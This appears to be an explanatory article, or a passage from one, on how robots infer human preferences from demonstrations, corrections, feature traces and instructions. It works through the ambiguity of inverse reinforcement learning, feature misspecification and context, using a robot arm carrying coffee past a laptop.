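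Both of the more careful rules depend on limits that the demonstration does not supply. Suppose the robot treats every $k$ from 1.33 to 5 as equally likely. The average is 3.17, just under the threshold, so the on-average rule picks the direct path. With an upper limit of 10, the average is 5.67 and the rule picks the detour. The worst-case rule switches at the same upper limit. With a limit of 5, the direct path can lose at most the equivalent of 0.5 metres of path and the detour 0.6, but with a limit of 10 the direct path can lose 2.0. Lazzati and Metelli show that even giving equal weight to all reward functions within fixed limits, a popular and seemingly neutral choice, favours some behaviours over others. Their correction for this bias makes the robot's guess less arbitrary but does not remove the need to guess.

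### What unlimited demonstrations leave open

More varied demonstrations would narrow down $k$. Some ambiguities remain however many demonstrations the robot sees in one setting.

The simplest example of ambiguity is a reward function that is zero everywhere. Every action is then equally good, so any demonstration counts as optimal. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described all the reward functions that make a given behaviour optimal. To avoid degenerate solutions like the zero reward, they preferred functions under which departing from the demonstrated behaviour leads to much lower reward. Under the noisily rational model, a person with no preferences would move at random, so a zero reward poorly explains someone who keeps curving around a laptop.

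Reward shaping is harder to rule out. It changes the reward for each step to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here action $a$ leads from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, and $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each situation. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Suppose there is no discounting, and the arm gains a point for every centimetre it moves towards its destination and loses one for every centimetre it moves away. If it starts 100 centimetres away, it collects 100 points by any route, so the points don't affect which route is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping never changes the best behaviour. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, it is the only change guaranteed to preserve the best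 behaviour without further assumptions about the environment.

Shaping can do harm if the robot plans with a discount factor $\gamma_2$ that differs from the $\gamma_1$ it assumed for the person. The shaping terms then no longer cancel, and an extra reward of $(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,\Phi(s')$ remains at each step. If $\gamma_1 = 0.99$ and $\gamma_2 = 0.95$, the robot gets 4 extra points each time it reaches a state where $\Phi$ is 100, regardless of what the person wants. Because $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny difference between the discount factors can outweigh the person's real preferences.

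Demonstrations also don't show how an action's average reward is divided among its possible outcomes. Suppose that carrying the cup quickly spills coffee one time in ten. One reward function gives 1 point for a quick delivery without a spill and −9 for a spill, which averages 0. Another gives 0 whether or not the coffee spills. Both give −1 for carrying the cup slowly. People with these two reward functions behave identically, and mostly carry the cup quickly. If the robot has a looser grip and spills half the time when it carries the cup quickly, quick carrying averages −4 under the first reward function and still 0 under the second, so only the first person would want the robot to slow down.

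Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that these are nearly the only ambiguities left when the person is noisily rational and the robot knows her $\beta$. With unlimited demonstrations in one environment, the robot can determine her reward function except for shaping, the division among outcomes, and the rewards in situations that nobody could reach. All three are harmless in that environment because every remaining reward function ranks the possible behaviours in the same way. If the person always acts optimally, the robot can find the best behaviour but usually not how she would rank the alternatives, which matters if the best one is unavailable.

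The guarantee disappears when actions have different effects in the new environment. Skalse and colleagues show that if an action's effects have changed, reward functions that fit the demonstrations can give it any average value. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this result to arbitrarily small changes in the environment or the discount factor, after which the true and inferred reward functions can be as far apart as their scale from 0 to 1 allows. These are worst cases, and they allow the reward to depend on each outcome in any way. Limiting the reward function to path length and distance from the laptop excludes most of them, but may leave out a feature the person cares about.

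Comparisons can leave less ambiguity about the reward than demonstrations, and they can reveal more when the person judging sometimes makes errors. Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the paths. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a known $\beta$, someone who prefers one path 73% of the time also reveals how much better it is. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind between path segments determine the reward for every transition that can occur. The result depends on people's errors following the model exactly.

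### When the robot has the wrong model of the person

No behavioural model predicts people exactly, so it matters which errors in the model a robot can tolerate. Skalse and Abate identify these errors for the standard models. With the noisily rational model, a wrong value of $\beta$ does not affect the inferred ranking of behaviours in the training environment, because it only multiplies all the rewards by the same number. Any other error can change the full ranking.

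The robot can still find the best behaviour under a much wider range of errors. The person's mistakes can follow any pattern, as long as her most likely action in every situation is the best one. An occasional wobble in the arm's path is therefore fairly harmless under the noisily rational model, whereas a model that assumes perfect choices tolerates no errors. But if the owner habitually misjudges the distance to the laptop from where she sits, her most common action is wrong, and more demonstrations will only make the robot more certain of the wrong preference.

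Psychologists have found many such regular departures. People often discount delayed rewards in a way that makes their choices inconsistent over time, and they treat risky options differently from safe ones with the same average reward. Researchers can build these tendencies into the behavioural model. Chan and colleagues (2021), whose experiments Skalse and Abate summarise, found that a wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but a more accurate model reduced them.

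Learning the behavioural model and the reward function together from the same behaviour doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because a person who always chooses the best action for a reward function behaves exactly like one who always chooses the worst action for its negative. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that preferring the simplest overall explanation does not rule out such degenerate answers. The robot therefore needs some assumption about people from outside the demonstrations.

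### The case for rewards over copied actions

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's description of the reward function as the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A survey by Arora and Doshi (2018) gives the related argument that a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless while the reward function still applies. The argument has four premises:

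1. The person wants the same things in the new setting as in the demonstrations.
2. Her demonstrations reflect what she wants, apart from small random errors.
3. The demonstrations identify her reward function, or at least one that recommends the same behaviour in the new setting.
4. The robot can work out how to earn a high reward in the new setting.

If all four hold, the robot will do what she wants even where a copied policy has no relevant example to follow.

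A demonstrator who holds back is a problem for the first premise. The owner may lead the arm slowly because she is nervous about hitting the laptop while she teaches. A robot that infers a lasting preference for slow movement will keep carrying her coffee slowly after the lesson, when that reason no longer applies. A copied policy would be just as slow, so this is not a reason to prefer copying. A person's preferences can also depend on circumstances, such as how full the cup is, and a reward function that ignores those circumstances will not transfer.

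The second premise often fails because the robot is hard to control. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, lists awkward teleoperation, robots with many joints and people's cognitive limits as reasons demonstrations are often worse than what the person wants. He later adds in *Efficient Robot Learning via Interaction with Humans* that demonstrations are unreliable even in driving, which people are usually thought to do well.

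A motion the person cannot perform may mislead the robot more than one she performs clumsily. Suppose the owner's $k$ is 5 and she wanted the arm to pass 60 centimetres from the laptop, but she couldn't reach far enough to lead it there. If the robot assumes that the 1.9-metre path was available, it will infer that $k$ is below 2.5 because she didn't take it. In the new room it will then take the direct path past the laptop, which she doesn't want. A policy that copied her would at least have kept the arm 40 centimetres away, as she did. Freedman and colleagues (2020), also cited by Skalse and Abate, found that a wrong assumption about the available options can be catastrophic for reward inference.

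Comparisons avoid this problem because she may recognise the wider path as better when the robot shows it to her, even if she cannot demonstrate it. However, with a linear reward, one error-free comparison only narrows the possible weights to one side of a straight boundary, such as the 1.33 threshold. Bıyık therefore combines comparisons with demonstrations, which each contain more information.

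The third premise can fail even with a flawless demonstrator, as the two-path example shows. The fourth requires the robot to predict what its actions will do in the new room, or to practise there. Without that practice, compounding error remains a risk even for a robot that knows the reward function.

### Narrowing the set of rewards

Demonstrations in other rooms can reduce the ambiguity. If the owner takes the detour in the second room, $k$ is above 3.33, and if she takes the direct path, $k$ is between 1.33 and 3.33. In the direct-path case, a demonstration in a third room, where the same gain requires 0.7 metres of extra travel, would halve the range by showing whether $k$ is above or below 2.33. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work which reported that, under suitable conditions, two sufficiently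 different environments are enough to determine a noisily rational person's reward function up to a constant.

Villin and colleagues also tested how much variety helps. They generated small artificial environments with 20 situations and five actions, gave each method 100 demonstrations, and measured its largest loss of reward across 1,000 new environments. They compared a set of ten training environments that all differed from one another about equally with a set that included some near-duplicates and some very unusual environments. The table shows the losses multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

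| Method | Evenly different environments | Unevenly different environments |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Reward inference, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying designed for varied environments | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Reward inference, each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward inference, most informative environment next | 2.9 | 12.6 |

Reward inference did worse than plain copying when the demonstrations came from a single environment. It did far better when the environments were evenly varied, but so did a copying method built for variety, so most of the improvement came from the variety itself. The advantage of reward inference was clearer when the environments differed unevenly and the learner could choose where to ask for the next demonstration. The most informative environments were sometimes ones where the task was impossible. In mazes with every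 goal blocked off, the demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that no reachable place was better than another.

This experiment isolates the third premise. The simulated demonstrators followed the noisily rational model exactly, and the learner knew their $\beta$ and could calculate the best behaviour in every new environment. None of these conditions holds when a tired person leads a heavy robot arm through an unfamiliar kitchen, so the figures probably overstate how well reward inference works.

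Demonstrating a task in several rooms is also a lot of work, and giving a short instruction may take less effort. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm to carry a coffee mug past a laptop and a person. They note that a single curved path could mean "avoid the laptop", "stay close to the person", both, or simply that the user likes curves. In their method, a language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks which of 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. Training then penalises the reward function for changing when the irrelevant numbers change. In simulation, the method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than an earlier one that used the instruction only as an extra input.

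The demonstration can also clarify an ambiguous instruction. When the instruction was just "Stay away", a language model compared the demonstrated path with the shortest one and recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time on average. The researchers then tested the reward functions on 1,200 demonstrations that two experts gave on a real robot arm. When the robot used each reward function to pick a path, the average loss was 44.8% lower with the language model's markings than with the earlier method.

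An instruction like "Stay away from the laptop" identifies the relevant feature but not the rate at which the person would trade it for others. Owners with a $k$ of 2 and a $k$ of 5 would both say it. If the owner doesn't mention the plant beside the laptop, she may be happy for the arm to brush past the leaves, or she may not have noticed that it would.

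## Features: which aspects of a situation the robot takes into account

A robot can learn a preference only over features that its reward function contains. If nothing in the function depends on the plant beside the laptop, a path through the leaves and an equally long path around them get the same score whatever the weights, so no number of demonstrations will teach the arm to avoid the plant.

Bobu (2023), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, argues that designers cannot list every feature in advance. Almost any designer would think of efficient movement and the angle of the cup, but a user may also care how close the arm comes to her or to an expensive laptop, and people disagree about what counts as close. Standard reward learning still assumes that someone has specified the relevant features before deployment, as *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive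 Robot Behavior* (2026) points out.

The simplest of three possible faults is a missing feature. Suppose the robot's only features are path length and how level the cup stays, and the owner pushes the arm into a detour around the laptop. The detour is longer and the cup is no more level, so the robot either learns that she likes long paths or treats the push as a mistake.

A spurious feature is irrelevant but happens to vary with the relevant one. If the laptop stood at the left edge of the table in every demonstration, "stay away from the laptop" and "keep to the right" fit the demonstrations equally well. A robot that learned to keep to the right will carry the coffee over the laptop once someone moves the laptop to that side. More demonstrations of the same scene don't help, as with causal confusion in copied policies.

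Features can also be entangled, so that one correction changes several of them. For example, the owner pushes the arm away from the laptop and accidentally tips the cup. The robot has features for both the arm's distance from the laptop and the cup's tilt, but it can't tell from the push alone that she meant to change only the distance.

### One feature per push

Losey and colleagues treat a push as evidence about the weights. The robot extends the push into the whole path that the person seems to want, $\tau_h$, and compares it with the path it had planned, $\tau_r$:

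$$w' = w + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\tau_h) - \Phi(\tau_r)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the list of feature totals along a path, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. A feature gains weight if its total is higher on the person's path and loses weight if it is lower. The robot then replans the task with the new weights.

Ten people tried this on three cup-carrying tasks, one of which involved a laptop. They pushed the learning robot less hard and for less time than an arm that gave way to each push and then returned to its original path, but they didn't find the learning robot more predictable.

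The update also includes the accidental effects of a push. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1 and the weights for distance from the laptop and keeping the cup level are 0 and 1. A person pushes the arm away from the laptop and accidentally tilts the cup, which raises the total for distance by 0.5 and lowers the total for levelness by 0.2. The new weights are 0.5 and 0.8, so the arm will avoid the laptop but let the cup tilt more.

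In *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues proposed updating only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the example, the weights then become 0.5 and 1. This works if the features are on comparable scales and the change the person intended is the largest. If the same push had lowered the total for levelness by 0.6, the robot would have learned to tolerate tilt and would have learned nothing about the laptop.

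Losey and colleagues simulated a person who wanted the cup closer to the table but also tended to pull it towards themselves. This person had to correct the robot's arm at 5.24 time steps on average when the robot updated every weight, and at 3.56 when it updated only one. The two rules performed identically when the simulated person made perfect corrections.

A study with 12 people gave more mixed results. When both the cup's angle and its height above the table needed correcting, updating one feature at a time produced more accurate final weights. When only the height was wrong, this method protected the cup's angle from unintended changes but learned the height less well, probably because some pushes changed the angle more, so the robot learned nothing about height from them. With one-at-a-time updates, participants felt they had to undo fewer mistakes, and the robot made fewer updates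 in the wrong direction in both tasks. How hard and how long people pushed did not differ significantly between the rules.

The timing of the push may also indicate the reason for it. If the owner lets the arm pass the plant and stops it just before the laptop, the plant is less likely to be the reason. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people and found that the robot's behavior before an intervention helped predict when people would intervene, while the corrected path was better for inferring where they wanted the arm to go. The study did not test whether timing identifies the feature a person has in mind.

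None of this helps if the robot lacks the right feature. The one-feature rule will still pick whichever of the robot's features changed the most, so the robot will learn something false.

### Showing the robot a new feature

A robot first has to detect that a feature is missing. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) explain in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that tracking uncertainty isn't enough, because a robot that does only this estimates which of its hypotheses is most likely to be correct but doesn't allow for the possibility that all of them may be wrong.

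A correction that looks random can be a sign that the robot lacks a relevant feature. Suppose the robot puts a weight of 1 on short paths and has no feature for the laptop. The owner pushes the arm from a path of 1.0 metre onto one of 1.4 metres. If these were the only options, the probability of her choice under the noisily rational model would be $1/(1+e^{0.4\beta})$. This is 12% for $\beta = 5$ and reaches its maximum of 50% at $\beta = 0$, where she chooses at random. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) treats a very low estimate of $\beta$ as a sign that the robot's features cannot explain the correction.

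The robot then asks for feature traces, which are short movements from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to the laptop, the owner puts the gripper directly above it and leads the arm away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in several directions and from several heights. She does not have to carry a cup or complete the task.

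A small neural network $\phi_\psi$ learns to give each situation $s$ a feature value between 0 and 1. The training signal is the order of the situations along each trace:

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi_\psi(s)}}{e^{\phi_\psi(s)} + e^{\phi_\psi(s')}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, but it compares the strength of one feature instead of the reward for a whole path. Training raises the probability that each earlier situation has a higher value than each later one. If the network gives 0.9 to a point above the laptop and 0.2 to a later point, the model gives the correct order a probability of 67%. Training also pushes the network to give all the starting points the same value, and all the end points the same value. The end points therefore show how far from the laptop counts as "away" for this person.

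One trace provides a lot of training data. The traces averaged 39 situations, and a trace of that length contains 741 pairs. Ten such traces give 7,410 ordered pairs, plus 90 that match up the starts and ends. Traces do not show how much the feature matters, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes them as a purely supplementary form of feedback. In Bobu and colleagues' method, the robot gives the new feature a weight of zero and then sets the weight from the push that revealed the problem.

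Bobu and colleagues compared this with learning the whole reward function from demonstrations. They used a real robot arm with seven joints and three tasks, each with two known features and one missing feature. The missing feature was closeness to a laptop, distance from the table or closeness to a person. To learn the whole reward function, they trained a neural network on full demonstrations, which averaged 61 situations each, and also gave it the known features.

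The reward function learned with traces was closer to the true one than the function learned from demonstrations for every amount of data tested, up to ten of either. Its error fell steadily with more traces. More demonstrations brought no such improvement, and the results depended heavily on which demonstrations the network received. The researchers then planned paths between 100 random pairs of start and end points, and the paths based on traces also scored better. However, each true reward was a weighted sum of a few features, which suits a method that learns features one at a time.

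Twelve people new to the method then gave ten traces per feature by dragging a simulated arm with a cursor. The reward functions built from their features were still better than those learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm, although an expert supplied the pushes that set the weights. All twelve had technical backgrounds. The researchers also told them which feature to teach, whereas an owner who feels uneasy about the arm's movement would first have to work out why.

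Traces can contain spurious features too. The network's input was 27 numbers giving the positions of the robot's joints and the objects, and the gripper's orientation. Positions and orientations varied together in the traces, which made it hard to train on both, so Bobu and colleagues used only one kind at a time. A later version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), also lets a person teach every feature separately before showing the robot how to combine them.

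### Marking what matters with an instruction

Masked Inverse Reinforcement Learning deals mainly with spurious features. Hwang and colleagues penalise the reward function for reacting to any of the 19 numbers describing the scene that the language model has not marked as relevant to the instruction. The penalty is

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \sum_{s}\sum_{j=1}^{19} (1 - m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell)\,\big|$$

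The mark $m_j$ is 1 if number $j$ is relevant to the instruction $\ell$ and 0 if it isn't. The situation $s^{(j)}$ is a copy of $s$ with random noise added to number $j$ alone. Suppose the instruction is "Stay away from the laptop". If shifting the person's position changes the reward from 4 to 2.5, that adds 1.5 to the penalty. The same change in reward after shifting the laptop adds nothing, because the laptop's position is relevant to the instruction. Training minimises the usual error in explaining the demonstrations plus $\lambda L_{\text{mask}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

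For each of five features, a simulated user could want more, want less or not care, which gives 242 different preferences. The method generalised well from as few as five demonstrations per preference. Hwang and colleagues also tried deleting the numbers not marked as relevant. That worked with perfect marks but poorly with the language model's marks, because the robot could never recover a relevant number that the model had not marked.

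The quality of the marks depends on how clear the instruction is. The table compares clear instructions with ambiguous ones, such as "Stay away" or "Table", before and after a language model used the demonstration to clarify them.

| Instruction | Marked numbers that were relevant | Relevant numbers that were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 53% | 91% |
| Clarified | 71% | 88% |
| Clear | 79% | 100% |

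Clarifying an instruction removed many irrelevant marks and a few relevant ones, but it helped overall. With clarified instructions and the penalty, the learned reward function picked the better of two paths 21.4% more often than the earlier method did with ambiguous instructions. The earlier method used language only as an extra input. These tests covered only preferences about a single feature.

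In the test on a real arm, the language model's marks reduced the average loss by 44.8% compared with the earlier method, while perfect marks reduced it by 59.4%. Mistakes in the language model's marks therefore left the loss about 36% higher than it was with perfect marks.

The language model can only mark information contained in the 19 numbers, which cover the gripper, the person, the laptop and the height of the table. If the owner said "Stay away from the plant", the model would have nothing to mark.

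### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Dragging the arm away from a laptop also moves it away from everything nearby, changes its posture and may lengthen its path. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) hold the arm's motion fixed and let the person change the scene. The robot replays its path over the laptop, and the person moves the laptop until the path is acceptable. Only the laptop moves, so the arm's speed, posture and path length stay the same and cannot explain the edit.

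The edits form feature traces, and the robot learns from them much as it does from arm movements. The most consistent version describes the gripper's position relative to each object. Moving the laptop 20 centimetres to the left then has the same effect as moving the gripper 20 centimetres to the right, so the robot can learn the same feature from either kind of trace.

Ngui and colleagues compared this relational model with two graph neural networks, which work out the relations between objects on their own, and with the original method of Bobu and colleagues. They ran each model with five random seeds for each number of traces tested. In a scene with only a laptop to avoid, all four models learned the feature from arm movements, but only the relational model learned it consistently from both kinds of trace.

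The clearest test added a harmless cup next to the laptop. When the researchers moved the arm, every model learned to avoid the area where the two objects had stood, and none connected the feature with the laptop. When they moved the laptop, the relational model learned something close to the correct feature, the graph networks learned to avoid too large an area, and the original method still failed to single out the laptop. A third test used arm movements and concerned a preference that depends on whether the robot is carrying an open or a closed cup.

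The researchers made all the traces themselves, so the results show what the signal can teach but not whether ordinary users would provide good edits. It is also easier to tell from an edit which object matters than why it matters. Sliding the laptop away from the arm may bring it closer to the edge of the table or further from the cup beside it, and the owner could care about either. In her own kitchen, she might also move the laptop because she needs it. Ngui and colleagues use extended reality, where a person can move virtual objects around a virtual robot, so it is at least clear when an edit is meant as teaching.

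### Named features or a learned representation

The alternative to teaching separate features is end-to-end learning, in which a network maps camera images or other raw measurements directly to a reward or an action and forms its own internal representation. Its main advantage is that nobody has to know which features to list. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a person may be unable to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort, even if she knows she wants it. A network trained on her behaviour might still learn which movements make her uncomfortable.

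People also don't always talk in terms of the robot's features. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues) combines a physical correction with a spoken comment. A language model estimates which features the comment concerns, how their weights should change and how certain that change is. The less certain the change, the more the robot relies on the physical correction. In a simulated arm task, the error in the learned weights was 0.102 with physical corrections alone and 0.044 with both. When the comment was used only to mark the relevant features, the error was 0.100, so most of the gain came from also using it to estimate the change in the weights.

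The improvement was smaller when 15 non-experts corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel and their voices. The error was 0.58 with steering alone, 0.57 when only the words determined the update and 0.46 with both. Participants often said things like "move to the right lane", while the robot's features included the distances to cones, puddles and other cars.

The argument for named features is that a single user can provide little data. A network with many inputs can fit ten demonstrations in many ways, most of which fail when the scene changes. The models in the LIBERO tests had far more data and still learned to reach for locations instead of objects. A named feature limits the possible fits, and the user can check it. For example, she can ask to see closeness to the laptop as a map of the table and check whether the laptop is in the right place.

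The evidence favours named features for learning one person's preference from a few examples, but it comes from small networks and short lists of measurements. The end-to-end method in Bobu and colleagues' comparison was a two-layer network with no pretraining, so its poor results are little evidence of how a large vision-language-action model would perform. Named features also depend on object recognition, which pretrained networks do well. The robot can't measure the laptop's distance from the cup until the laptop has been found. A sensible division would be for a pretrained network to recognise the objects and for the owner to teach the robot which of them matter to her.

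### When common sense does not fit the person

Language models can suggest features because many preferences are widely shared. Evidence from text assistants gives a rough idea of how much is shared. In tests with no information about the user, general reward models picked the response that suited a particular user 70–75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which reports these results, attributes the remaining gap of more than 20 percentage points to personal preferences, although ordinary errors may account for some of it. The balance between shared and personal preferences could be quite different for robots.

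Suppose that the laptop no longer works, and the owner wants the coffee kept away from a watercolour drying beside it, but she says only "Be careful with the coffee". A language model will probably mark the laptop as relevant and leave out the painting. The masking penalty then makes it harder for the robot to learn what she wants, even if it has measured the painting's position. Enough demonstrations may outweigh the penalty if $\lambda$ is small. If the system deletes unmarked numbers, the robot can't learn her preference however many demonstrations she gives.

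A language model can choose the right features and still combine them badly. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model wrote a reward function for a simulated walking robot. It correctly chose forward speed, upright posture and torso height, but combined them in a way that rewarded standing still. Training had to cancel part of this reward before the robot could make progress, and the robot learned more slowly than with a simple reward for staying upright. But on a set of simulated arm tasks, the language model's reward was the best of the three starting points tested.

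A person's demonstrations can reveal relevant features that common sense would miss. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, consider the instruction "throw away the can" from a user who prefers to keep the robot away from electronics. Nothing in the instruction suggests to a language model that a laptop or a drill is relevant. The robot compares two demonstrations of the same instruction in different scenes. If the paths differ in a way that the instruction doesn't explain, the robot gives the language model descriptions of both scenes and asks which hidden preference could explain the difference. The model is then likely to answer "avoid electronics", and it can mark the laptop as relevant in later scenes too.

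This works when the preference is unspoken but easy to guess. The owner of the watercolour could demonstrate the task with and without the painting on the table, and a language model would probably infer that the painting explains the difference. It would have much less information to work with if she asked for her favourite cup. When no explanation stands out, Peng and colleagues have the robot ask the person to describe the preference in her own words.

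## Context: what a preference requires when the setting changes

A robot with the right features still has to work out how to apply them in the present situation. The owner who keeps a full cup 40 centimetres from her laptop may be happy for the arm to carry the cup over the keyboard once it is empty. Her preference carries over to a new setting if the concern behind it still applies there and the robot does what that concern now requires, even if she never demonstrated it.

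In terms of a reward function, let $c$ be the context, meaning the circumstances that can change what a preference requires, and let $r(\tau, c)$ be the reward for trajectory $\tau$ in that context. The best trajectory is

$$\tau^*(c) = \arg\max_\tau \; r(\tau, c)$$

If the cup is empty today, the requirement has changed because $c$ is different, and the best path may change too, although $r$ is the same. If the owner changes her mind, $r$ itself changes, and the best path can differ even when the cup, laptop and table are the same.

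### Changed preferences and changed requirements

The owner's reason for keeping a full cup away from her laptop determines whether an empty cup needs the same detour. If she is worried about spilled coffee, the robot can take the direct path with the empty cup, and her preference hasn't changed. But she may be worried about a heavy mug falling on the screen, in which case the empty cup needs the detour too. If she always demonstrated with a full cup, her demonstrations fit both concerns.

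When a robot carries a full cup of coffee near a paper notebook, someone who wants liquids kept away from anything that water damages will want it to detour around the notebook, even though no notebook appeared in her demonstrations. Someone who cares only about electronics won't. Neither person has changed her mind, but the robot hasn't identified which concern was behind the demonstrations.

A robot arm can pass over a cold stove but has to keep away once the stove heats up. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) use this case in *Context Matters* to argue that a new context often changes only how much each feature matters, not the preference itself.

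Preferences also change. After a month of watching the arm, the owner may no longer mind a full cup passing 20 centimetres from the same laptop, and the robot then needs new weights. Van der Spaa (2024), in *Learning Human Preferences for Physical Human-Robot Cooperation*, notes that preferences are highly personal, depend on the partner a person is working with and may shift over time. A robot that confuses a change in preference with a change in setting can do damage. If it watches the owner lead an empty cup over the laptop and concludes that she cares less about the laptop, it will take the next full cup over the keyboard.

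An obvious test of whether a user has changed her mind is to keep the circumstances fixed and see whether she still wants the same thing. But the robot can only compare circumstances it observes. *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning* (Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues, 2023) describes a user who wants the arm to pass an obstacle on the near side because of a wall on the far side that the robot doesn't know about. The robot learns to prefer the near side and will stick to it in a room without a wall. If the user then demonstrates a path on the far side, the robot will treat this as a change of mind.

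### New layouts: reusing path and timing preferences

Avaei and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, studied the simplest kind of new context, in which only the positions of the start, the goal and one obstacle change. A person leads the arm through a full demonstration. The robot compares the demonstration with its own plan and updates its weights with the rule that Losey and colleagues used for pushes. The features are the arm's height above the table, its distance from the obstacle, the side on which it passes the obstacle, and its speed. Speed has separate weights close to the obstacle and far from it, so the robot can learn to slow down as it goes past.

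In a new layout, the robot first finds the best path and then the best timing along it. Avaei and colleagues separated these steps because, when they optimised both together, a reward for moving fast made the path longer and a reward for being in a certain area made the arm linger there. The robot also has fixed rewards of its own for short paths, avoiding collisions and moving slowly by default.

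Fourteen people used the system to move tomatoes past an obstacle in three layouts, each with their own path and speed preferences. Some slowed down near the obstacle and others sped up. Most were satisfied with the robot's first attempt in the later layouts, and on average they spent 16.5 seconds moving the arm. They taught speed just once, in a separate demonstration along a straight line, and couldn't correct it afterwards.

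In another experiment, all the participants taught the same three preferences: pass on the near side, stay far from the obstacle and keep high above the table. The robot's paths differed from people's own demonstrations by an average of about 15 centimetres in each of the three layouts. That was 14%, 20% and 17% of the distance between start and goal, which was 1.08, 0.74 and 0.88 metres respectively. Avaei and colleagues took the 14% as a sign that the method did better in the first layout, but the percentage was lower there because the distance was longer. Decoy paths designed to break one of the preferences were 19 to 29 centimetres off, and people rated them clearly lower. An error of 15 centimetres is acceptable for a bag of tomatoes, but it would matter to someone who wants her coffee 40 centimetres from a laptop.

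An earlier version of the work, Avaei's *Learning Human Preferences for Motion Planning in Robotic Manipulation* (2021), compared the method with dynamic movement primitives, a standard way of copying the shape of a movement. Avaei changed the layout in nine ways after one demonstration. The robot with a reward function passed the obstacle on the preferred side all nine times, while the copying method failed to do so six times. The comparison was uneven because the copying method had learned from a straight path with no obstacle, which didn't show which side the person preferred. In the 2023 article, every method learned from the same demonstration, and only the robot with separate path and speed rewards kept slowing down near the obstacle in the new layouts.

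The study also showed a risk in adding preferences and safety into one score. If a user strongly prefers that the robot stay close to an obstacle, the highest-scoring path may briefly hit it. Avaei reports one such collision, which the participant corrected with another demonstration. Raising the collision penalty helped only up to a point, after which it interfered with the preferences. A firm limit that no preference can outweigh would probably be safer, at least when the robot is carrying something dangerous to spill, such as hot coffee.

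This robot's only context is a set of positions, so it would treat a full cup and an empty one the same way. Avaei and colleagues suggest adding properties such as whether an object is sharp, fragile or liquid, but they expect that people would then have to give more demonstrations to cover the extra situations.

### New conditions: calibrated features

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues deal with changes in the condition of familiar objects, such as how full the cup is or how hot the stove is. They keep a person's weights fixed and reshape each feature to suit the context:

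$$r(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \theta_i \, \phi'_i\big(\phi_i(s),\, s\big)$$

Here $\phi_i(s)$ is one of $M$ ordinary features, such as the distance from the stove on a scale from 0 to 1. The calibrated feature $\phi'_i$ is a small neural network that takes this value and the whole situation $s$ and returns an adjusted value on the same scale. The person's weight $\theta_i$ applies to this adjusted value. The network learns from people's answers which parts of the situation count as context, so nobody has to label them.

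In their simulations, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues gave the simulated person this function for distance from the stove, where $\phi$ is the distance and $c$ is the heat, from 0 for off to 1 for high:

$$\phi' = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c = 0 \\ \min\big(\max\big((\phi+1)^2 + 2(c-1)^2 - 3,\; 0\big),\; 1\big) & \text{if } c > 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose a direct path comes within 0.6 of the stove on this scale and a detour stays 0.9 away. For simplicity, we score each path by its closest point. We also add an invented feature for directness, worth 1 on the direct path and 0.5 on the detour. The weights are 2 for the stove and 1 for directness.

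| Stove | Adjusted distance, direct | Adjusted distance, detour | Total, direct | Total, detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off (0) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Low (0.2) | 0.84 | 1 | 2.68 | 2.5 |
| High (1) | 0 | 0.61 | 1 | 1.72 |

With the same weights, the direct path scores higher when the stove is off or low, and the detour scores higher when the stove is on high. Someone with a weight of only 0.5 for the stove would want the direct path even at high heat, because it scores 1 and the detour about 0.8. That person has a different preference, even though the heat changes the feature in the same way.

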